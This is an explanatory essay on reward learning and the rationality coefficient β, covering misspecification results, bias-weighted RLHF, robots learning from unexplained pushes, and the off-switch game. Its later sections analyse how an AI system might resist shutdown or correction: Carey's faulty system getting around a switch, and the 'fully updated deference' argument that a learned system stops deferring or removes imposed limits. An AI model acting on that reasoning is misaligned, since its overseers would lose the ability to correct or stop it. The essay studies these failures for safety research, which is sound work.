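The designer also has to choose η. Grünwald and van Ommen warn that learning it by Bayesian updating does not solve the problem. In one of their experiments, updating corrected far too little, so they choose η by how well the system predicts each data point from the earlier ones. Robots that infer β together with the goal use Bayesian updating. The result about curves is a reason to doubt that the most probable β always gives the most reliable rewards, though it doesn't show that these robots fail.

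### When a wrong β does no harm

Choices determine only the product of β and reward, so if a developer assumes β = 1 when the labellers' β is 2, the learned differences in reward will be twice their true size, given enough answers. This does not change the order of the responses or of whole policies.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that a system using the softmax model still ranks policies correctly with any wrong β, but that it ranks them wrongly for some reward functions if the person chooses by any other rule. The proof assumes that the system knows exactly how often the person takes each action in every situation.

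The model tolerates more errors if the system only has to find the best policy. The system can then do so for anyone who takes each action at least sometimes and, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any worse one. The man who habitually takes the slower road to work doesn't meet this condition. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no errors.

The theorem assumes that β is the same for every choice. Suppose response A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth 3. Labellers compare A with B carefully, at β = 2, and C with B carelessly, at β = 0.5, and never compare A with C. A developer who assumes β = 1 for both comparisons infers that A is worth 2 and C only 1.5, so the reward model scores A above C even though C is better. Using separate coefficients for different questions or labellers could prevent this mistake.

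A change of scale can also matter when the system weighs the learned reward against something else. In RLHF, for example, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the trained language model close to a reference model.

### A handful of answers and a short list of rewards

A robot that learns from a few answers can go badly wrong if it assumes too high a β. Suppose a woman prefers A to B by 2 and her β is 1, so she picks A 88% of the time. The robot considers two equally likely possibilities, that she prefers A by 2 and that she doesn't care. She picks A four times and B once:

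| β the robot assumes | Probability that she prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.15% |

At β = 5, the model gives a mistake of this size a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake outweighs four correct choices. At β = 0.2, the robot is only a little less confident than it should be.

More answers would not help the robot that assumes β = 5, because she would still pick B 12% of the time. The robot would need to consider a third possibility, that she prefers A by 0.4, which predicts the right frequencies at β = 5. Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes the system can choose from all reward functions, including rescaled ones like this. A robot limited to a short list of rewards, or to weight vectors of a fixed length, may not have the rescaled version among its options.

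*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends erring towards a low β and gives three propositions to explain why:

1. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones at any β.
2. The robot becomes more confident in its conclusions as the assumed β rises.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of her choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

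The proof of the first proposition leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula, and the claim can fail when we include it. Suppose a person chooses between A and B, and the true reward function rates A higher by 1 while a second function rates it higher by 2. At β = 1, the probability of choosing A is 73% under the true function and 88% under the second, so the second function fits a choice of A better than the true one does. The advice to err toward a low β doesn't depend on this proposition, since the other two propositions explain why a high β makes the robot draw confident conclusions from mistakes.

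The same paper measures β by calibration. The researchers tell a person which reward function to pursue, collect her feedback and fit β to it. In simulated grids, they used four calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better decisions than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

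Calibration also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, but it made no difference when they were too optimistic about what would happen. A close fit did not guarantee that the robot would learn the right reward. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the softmax model matched their behaviour well, but about equally well under every candidate reward.

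This approach fits a separate β for each type of feedback. Seven people compared routes through a grid and also demonstrated routes with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which were close to perfect. Since the same people gave both kinds of feedback, a single β per person would have been wrong for at least one kind. The slippery controls were part of the task, so a low β for demonstrations is weak evidence of how rational the people were.

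The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because the person chooses among many routes, but a careless demonstrator often picks a route that reveals little. In simulations where all feedback had the same β, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high and less informative when it was low. A robot that assumes the wrong β can therefore request the less informative kind of feedback, as well as misinterpret the feedback it receives.

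### Biases that a single β misses

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested what happens when a robot treats a biased person as merely noisy. They simulated people with various biases in small random environments and had the robot infer each person's reward function from 64 candidates. When the robot assumed softmax choice with β = 10, it could end up with worse beliefs than it started with.

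In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The robot infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

A lower β would have limited the damage, since at β = 0 the robot keeps its starting beliefs. But a robot that inferred β from her behaviour might not lower it. She walks to the small reward every time, just as someone who preferred it would, so a wrong reward function combined with a high β explains her behaviour well.

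In many of the tests, all of which used simulated people, the robot did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, than when it used the softmax model. A biased person can also be easier to learn from than a rational one, provided that the robot has the right model of the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with one of four reward functions, so the robot could learn at most 1.39 nats about which one a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and revealed only 0.004 nats. Those who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 nats to a robot that knew how they planned, because some of them left the road to overtake while others merged.

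### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the learned reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies the same way. If the system has the wrong discount rate, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step she has to wait, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can be at least 0.5, even if the error is tiny. The same is true if the system is slightly wrong about the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

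Some reward functions are indistinguishable at one discount rate and very different at another. Suppose the robot assumes a rate of 0.98. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the door. Another also gives 980 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a rate of 0.98, the penalty is worth 980 on entry, so it cancels the kitchen reward and the robot can't tell the two functions apart. At the true rate of 0.99, the penalty is worth 990. If the robot learned the second function and acted on it at the true rate, it would treat each visit to the kitchen as a loss of 10, ten times the reward for reaching the door.

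Small errors in the observed choice frequencies can cause similar trouble. If a person picks A 51% of the time, the softmax model at β = 1 infers that she prefers A by 0.04. If the robot observes 49% instead, it infers the opposite preference, which is a complete reversal under Skalse and Abate's distance. The error seems minor if she hardly cares which option she gets, but if her β is really much lower than 1, she may care a great deal.

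Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove a negative result: when actions are continuous, a tiny change to the model can cause a very large error in the learned reward. But their proof changes the model at exactly the actions the person took, and they consider that kind of change unlikely in practice.

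The positive result assumes that only one set of reward parameters fits best and that the model is strongly log-concave. The second condition roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it does not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Under these assumptions, the average squared error in the parameters is at most a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore halves the bound on the distance between the learned and true parameters.

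Hong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the divergence itself when the model's discount rate is wrong, but this limit can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, the limit is 500. The flawless walker's divergence was only 0.38, even though the softmax model fitted the walker badly.

They also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. Ten people played, and a model trained to imitate them stood in for human behaviour. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation model. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to learn, and the assumed model was moving towards the same model that had generated the data.

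Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and don't establish when log-concavity holds. The two papers also address different questions. If a robot has to learn only the value of the door, it never considers payments and charges for the kitchen, so a slightly wrong discount rate may do little harm. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set contains the true reward. But a designer who restricts the set to guard against errors in the observation model is more likely to leave the true reward out.

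### Lowering β for answers that look biased

Calibration requires labellers to adopt a reward function that the developer gives them, which is hard to arrange for judgments about text. Horter and colleagues instead rely on a language model as judge. From its estimate, D, of the probability that an answer is biased, they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With the values they used on their larger dataset, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, β is 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. The formula therefore comes close to keeping some answers and deleting others.

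They assume, in line with the rationality reading, that labellers have true preferences that a bias can obscure, and try to recover what people would have said without the bias.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and another with about 29,000. They reduced each question to a pair of responses, one right and one reflecting the bias. They simulated human labellers' answers, usually preferring the biased response three times as often as the right one. They then trained a reward model on these answers and used it to train a small language model.

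If every answer has the same β, the three biased answers outweigh the right one, and the reward model learns to favour the biased response. For a single pair, the right response gets the higher reward once the β of the biased answers is less than a third of the β of the right answer. Lowering β equally for every answer can't change which response is favoured, because it only rescales the rewards. The models trained with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 all did about equally badly.

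On the larger dataset, the trained models gave the right answer this often:

| Biased answers for each right one | β = 1 | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The language model scored 42.4% before this training, so learning from mostly biased answers improved it when the judge set β and made it much worse when β was fixed. On the smaller dataset, the model scored 49.2% when the judge set β, compared with 9% to 10% when β was fixed. The 49.2% was 8.3 points above the model's score before this training, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement could be due to chance.

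The judge has to assess the chosen response as well as the question. In another test on the smaller dataset, lowering β for every answer to a question likely to trigger bias scored 9.4%, about the same as no adjustment. Judging the chosen response alone scored 54.6%. Someone who answers the Linda problem correctly has avoided a common mistake, and discounting that answer because the question is difficult would lose useful information.

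The main weakness of these tests is that the researchers knew the right answers in advance. They needed these answers to build the pairs, and they chose θ and k partly by how well the resulting β separated right answers from biased ones. On the larger dataset, they also used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the types where the judge tended to score pairs the wrong way round, and reversed its scores for those types. After this correction, the judge identified the more biased response in 82.2% of pairs. Developers who collect opinions on tone, detail or tact have no known right answers to check the judge against.

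### When the judge is missing something

Horter and colleagues tested the method with a worse judge by adding random noise to the judge's scores. Even with accuracy reduced to 57%, the average difference in β favouring the right answer, in pairs the judge got right, was larger than the average difference favouring the wrong answer, in pairs it got wrong. They did not retrain the language model on the noisier scores. Random noise also tends to average out, whereas a judge that misunderstands a type of question will make the same mistake every time.

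The trained model's improvement on each bias depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The model scored more than 80 points higher than the version with a fixed β on biases where the judge was over 85% accurate, but at most 1 point higher where the judge was under 55% accurate. Performance did not fall on the latter biases, but the fixed-β version was already getting almost everything wrong on them, so the test could hardly have detected any harm.

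A judge could do more damage where labellers are right for a reason missing from its information. Suppose three-quarters of labellers prefer a short reply to a long one because they read on their phones, but the judge lacks this fact and attributes their choice to avoiding the effort of reading. It gives a D of 0.5 to answers that favour the short reply and 0.3 to those that favour the long one. The reward model then rates the long reply about 2.6 higher and, at β = 1, predicts that 93% of people would choose it. A fixed β would have recovered the majority's preference.

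The judge may also share the labellers' biases. Horter and colleagues note that language models pick up biases from human text and feedback. They expect a model to find it easier to spot a bias than to avoid it, and the judge's high accuracy on some types supports this. But if the judge and the labellers misjudge the same kind of response, the biased answers keep a high β.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a law of probability. It is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, which one of their datasets includes. Someone who finishes a dull course because she has paid for it may be making a mistake, or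 she may value finishing what she starts. The experiments show that people often behave this way, but they don't show which explanation applies to a particular labeller.

If the developer treated β as a measure of confidence in the model, she would also look for what the low-β answers have in common. If most of them favour short replies, she could ask some of the labellers why. Once she learned that they were reading on phones, she could include the reading device in the reward model and restore the β of those answers.

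## When to defer to a person whose behaviour the model cannot explain

A developer can ask labellers why they prefer short replies before she trains a model. A robot arm has less time to respond when its owner pushes it and none of its candidate objectives explains the push. It has to do something with the cup it is holding, and a low β for every objective doesn't determine what it should do.

### What a robot can do about an unexplained push

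Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different tasks. If the robot and a person are working together, for example to carry something, the robot can stop and ask what she meant by a push once the most probable β is below a threshold for every objective. If the robot is doing its own task near her, it may be appropriate to dismiss the push and continue.

The robot can also plan under its wider belief, choosing the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the objectives and values of β it considers possible. This can have the same effect as dismissing the push. If all the probability is on β = 0, the push doesn't change the robot's belief about the objectives, so the robot keeps its old plan. In a variant, the robot multiplies each objective's cost by β. If two objectives are equally likely, but β is 5 for one and 0.5 for the other, the first counts ten times as much. The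 robot then concentrates on the parts of the task it understands, which may not include the reason for the push.

Treating β as confidence in the model does not by itself imply deference, because a robot can conclude that its model is missing something and still override the person. In the live study by Bobu and colleagues, the robot that used β̂ avoided learning wrong lessons largely by keeping the objective it already had.

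### Teaching the robot what it is missing

Another response is to add the missing feature to the model. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop. When the owner pushes the arm away, β̂ falls below a threshold and the robot asks her to teach it the missing feature. She does this with feature traces, in which she places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

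A neural network learns the feature from these traces. It takes the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Each position on a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 positions, the average length in the tests, gives 741 comparisons. The network is fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows for some of them being wrong because the person's hand was unsteady. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates its weights using the original push, which it could not explain before. From this it learns to keep the cup away from the laptop.

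When an expert gave the traces, the learned reward was closer to the true one than a reward learned from full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. Rewards built on their features were also more accurate than those learned from demonstrations, even though experts gave the demonstrations on a real arm.

The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether someone who pushes a robot on impulse can identify and demonstrate her reason. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to trace. The experiments tested the teaching but not the robot's decision to ask for it. If β̂ fell because the owner had stumbled against the arm, the robot would ask her to teach a feature that doesn't exist.

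*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, an extension from 2022, also lets a person teach each feature before she demonstrates the task. The robot therefore doesn't have to fail first, but somebody has to think of the features in advance.

### The off-switch game

Teaching takes time, and the robot may have to decide whether to go ahead before it has learned the feature. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this decision. A robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the action is worth to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0.

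If the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad for her. This is because she will stop the robot only when stopping is better for her, and the robot is trying to do what is better for her. A robot that is already certain what she wants gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if she might make a mistake.

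Suppose the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −3 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. If the robot waits, she follows the softmax formula and permits an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × U)). With p as the probability that she decides correctly, waiting is worth

0.6 × 3 × p − 0.4 × 3 × (1 − p) = 3p − 1.2

| β | Probability that she decides correctly | Value of waiting | Probability that the action is good if she objects |
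|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.135 | 60% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.25 | 25% |
| 1 | 95% | 1.66 | 7% |
| infinite | 100% | 1.80 | 0% |

Waiting is better than acting at once only if she is right more often than the robot's own best guess would be. That guess would be right 60% of the time, so β must be above 0.135. If the robot were 90% sure that the action was good, she would have to be right more than 90% of the time, which requires a β above 0.73.

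Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They use a temperature, but with β as a multiplier the advantage of waiting is

β × σ² × E[p(U) × (1 − p(U))] − |μ| × P(overrule)

where E means the average over the robot's belief, p(U) is the probability that she permits the action and P(overrule) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because she is more likely to overrule it when it is wrong. At β = 0 only the loss remains, and it equals half of |μ|. The example gives the same result, since waiting at β = 0 is worth 0.3 less than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, from 2017, regards the bell curve and the softmax person as unrealistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis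 of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and proves that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler's decision would give almost no evidence of whether the car was doing it.

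### An objection that the model treats as noise

An adult who objects for a reason the model leaves out can get the same β as the toddler. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from her objection, so its probability that the action is good stays at 60% and it prefers to act without consulting her. This follows whether β is read as a measure of her rationality or of the model's confidence.

To give her objection weight, the designer has to add the possibility that it has a cause outside the model. Let m be the probability, once she has objected, that the action would do an unseen harm and be worth −6. Otherwise its expected value is still 0.6. Acting is then worth

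0.6 × (1 − m) − 6 × m

and stopping is better once m exceeds 0.6/6.6, or about 9%. The threshold is low because stopping for no reason loses 0.6, while ignoring a real warning loses 6. In general, if the model values the action at v and the unseen harm would make it worth −h, the robot should stop when m exceeds v / (v + h).

If she always objects when there is an unseen harm and otherwise objects half the time at random, her objection brings m to the threshold even when the robot's initial probability of such a harm is only about 4.8%. The objection is evidence of harm because it is more likely when there is one, even though the model can't describe the harm.

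The designer has to choose values for m and h. They could estimate m by asking people about a sample of unexplained objections and counting how many had a good reason. Bobu and colleagues' robot estimated something similar for pushes, but it treated a high probability as a reason not to learn from the push, whereas in the off-switch game a high probability would be a reason to stop. No similar method can measure h for harms that nobody has thought of. With h = 600, the robot would stop at any m above 0.1%, so a designer who allowed for very large harms would build a robot that almost anyone could stop at any time.

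### Obedience when features are missing

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction in which a person gives a series of orders and the robot decides whether to follow each one. It proves that if the robot's model is right, inferring her preferences and acting on them yields at least as much expected reward as following every order. The two policies are equally good only if she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns her preferences more slowly.

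Simulated robots behaved differently when their models had the wrong features. A robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, and still did better than one that simply followed orders. An error in β did not change the actions of a robot that used only the best-fitting rewards, but it can change those of a robot that also relies on a prior.

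Milli and colleagues therefore propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first few orders unconditionally. For each one, it finds the reward function that best explains that order alone and checks whether the order is the best action under it. If the check fails too often, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. Suppose a robot can carry a cup low, at a medium height or high, and its model includes only height. No weight on height makes medium the best choice, so an owner who orders it probably cares about something else. In simulations that used the first ten orders, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with the right features did equally well either way.

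The test becomes weaker as the robot learns about more features because a rich enough hypothesis space can explain any order, just as it can explain any demonstration. Extra features thus make the robot more obedient, but they also make missing features harder to detect. The test can also fail because the person is careless. Someone choosing at random will often pick the medium height, and the robot would then obey orders it should have questioned.

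### Errors that remove the reason to listen

Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these guarantees depend on the robot's beliefs being right. He asks whether a system with a programming error would still be corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, defines a corrigible system as one that doesn't work against its operators when they try to shut it down.

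In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. The system is unsure which, and it has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. With the error, the risky action looks better than the safe one whatever the person wants, so no order can change the system's choice. In 5% of games, it takes the risky action and loses 50. Even if every other game earned 2, the average would be −0.6.

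An off switch doesn't help if the faulty system decides for itself whether to obey it. The system is uncertain about the person's preferences, but every preference it considers favours continuing, so its m, in terms of the earlier example, is zero.

Carey then considers a system with a hard-wired switch. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This earns 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the advantage disappears if the faulty system finds a way around the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes working systems shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the system would have earned by continuing succeeds if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the system's total reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

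The example is artificial, so it shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Carey argues that a wrong prior or discount rate could have the same effect. He also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' test would miss. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly, but it then performs the bad one. A β fitted to those orders would be as high as possible.

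Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to disable it. The module doesn't have to interpret the person's behaviour, so β doesn't affect it. It would also shut the system down if a toddler pressed the switch, so the designer has to decide who can reach it.

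### Fully updated deference

The LessWrong page *updated deference* argues that a system that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a response from MIRI, the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

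According to this argument, an uncertain system has a reason to let people stop it, because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it could do better by observing them until it has learned what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. In the off-switch example, waiting for a person with β = 1 is worth 1.66. A robot that could learn the value of the action for certain, without giving her the switch, would expect 1.80. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of their game, in which her decision is the robot's only source of information.

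When no further observation can change the system's belief, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a fixed reward function. A capable system could also foresee this and resist being switched off now so that it could later act on its improved knowledge.

One attempted fix is to make the system believe that it can't learn any more from people's behaviour. But the system has a reason to defer to people only if it can learn about the true goal from their behaviour, so this belief would also remove its reason to defer.

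If the system's hypothesis space contains what people want and its observation model is right, full updating leads to the right goal and the loss of deference does little harm. If either condition fails, the system could learn everything it can, settle on a wrong goal and have no reason to accept correction. *Updated deference* concludes that the system would need to believe that its own reasoning might go wrong even after accounting for people's objections, and treats how to build such a belief as an open problem.

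Keeping a probability m for causes outside the model helps, but m is also a belief that the system can update. Suppose a robot watches its owner keep cups away from a laptop and infers that she is protecting the laptop, when she is protecting herself. The wrong goal would explain every movement well, so the robot would lower m and be least willing to defer to her just when its goal was wrong. A designer could prevent m from falling below a fixed minimum, whatever the evidence. But that minimum would be a rule imposed on the system, like Carey's module, and a system able to change its own code might have a reason to remove it.

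### When the person is wrong

The opposite policy, blaming the model for every disagreement, also harms people. Suppose the commuter who wrongly thinks the fast road is closed uses a route planner. Each time she rejects the fast road, β̂ falls. If the planner responds by adding a preference for the slow road to her reward function, it will predict her choices perfectly. But it will also keep sending her the slow way, and nothing will prompt it to tell her that the fast road is open.

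Any behaviour can be explained by adding a value to the model, since some reward function makes any behaviour look optimal. But if a language model's developers took every common answer to the Linda problem as evidence of an unmodelled value, the model would learn to flatter people by giving the popular answer instead of correcting it. A system that never lowers its estimate of a person's reliability can't help her with the mistakes she most wants to avoid. To prevent this, Horter and colleagues lower β for answers that look biased.

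But a robot can stop when its owner objects without agreeing with her. It can keep its estimate of what she wants and tell her why it thinks the action is safe. The planner, for example, can take the slow road today and tell her that the fast one is open. If she then chooses the fast road, her objection came from a false belief. If she still refuses, it is more likely that she has a reason the planner doesn't know about.

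### What each response costs

The responses fail in different situations:

| Response to a low β | When it costs little | When it costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | She slipped, or she can easily object again | She was warning of a harm that the robot can't undo |
| Stop and ask | She is nearby and knows her reason | The robot has to act quickly, or asks constantly |
| Plan under the wider belief | The known objectives favour much the same action | All of them leave out what she cares about |
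| Add a feature | The same reason will come up again | Her input was a mistake, which the robot learns as a preference |
| Obey | Stopping is safe | She is reliably wrong, or stopping is dangerous |

Asking is most useful when the robot is close to undecided. Suppose her answer in the example with the unseen harm would reveal for certain whether the harm exists. Asking is worth only 0.06 at m = 1%, because the robot would nearly always go ahead anyway. It is worth 0.54 at m = 9%. At m = 50%, where the robot would otherwise stop, it is worth 0.30. If being asked is as bad for her as losing 0.1, the robot should ask whenever m is between about 2% and 83%.

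Even an answer from someone who never makes mistakes may leave doubt about what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a single action can't make a robot certain of one goal if every action that is best for that goal is also best for another. Suppose a woman presses a robot's stop button. If she wants the job abandoned, stopping is her only good option, but if she doesn't mind either way, stopping and continuing are equally good. If the robot initially gives a 50% probability that she wants the job abandoned, her pressing stop raises it to 67% at most, however high β is. Asking for her reason lets her choose from more responses than a button does.

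All these thresholds assume that stopping is worth 0, but stopping a car in fast traffic may be dangerous. If stopping in the example were worth −2, the robot should stop only when m exceeded 39%. An objection that should stop a robot arm holding a cup might therefore not be enough to stop the car.
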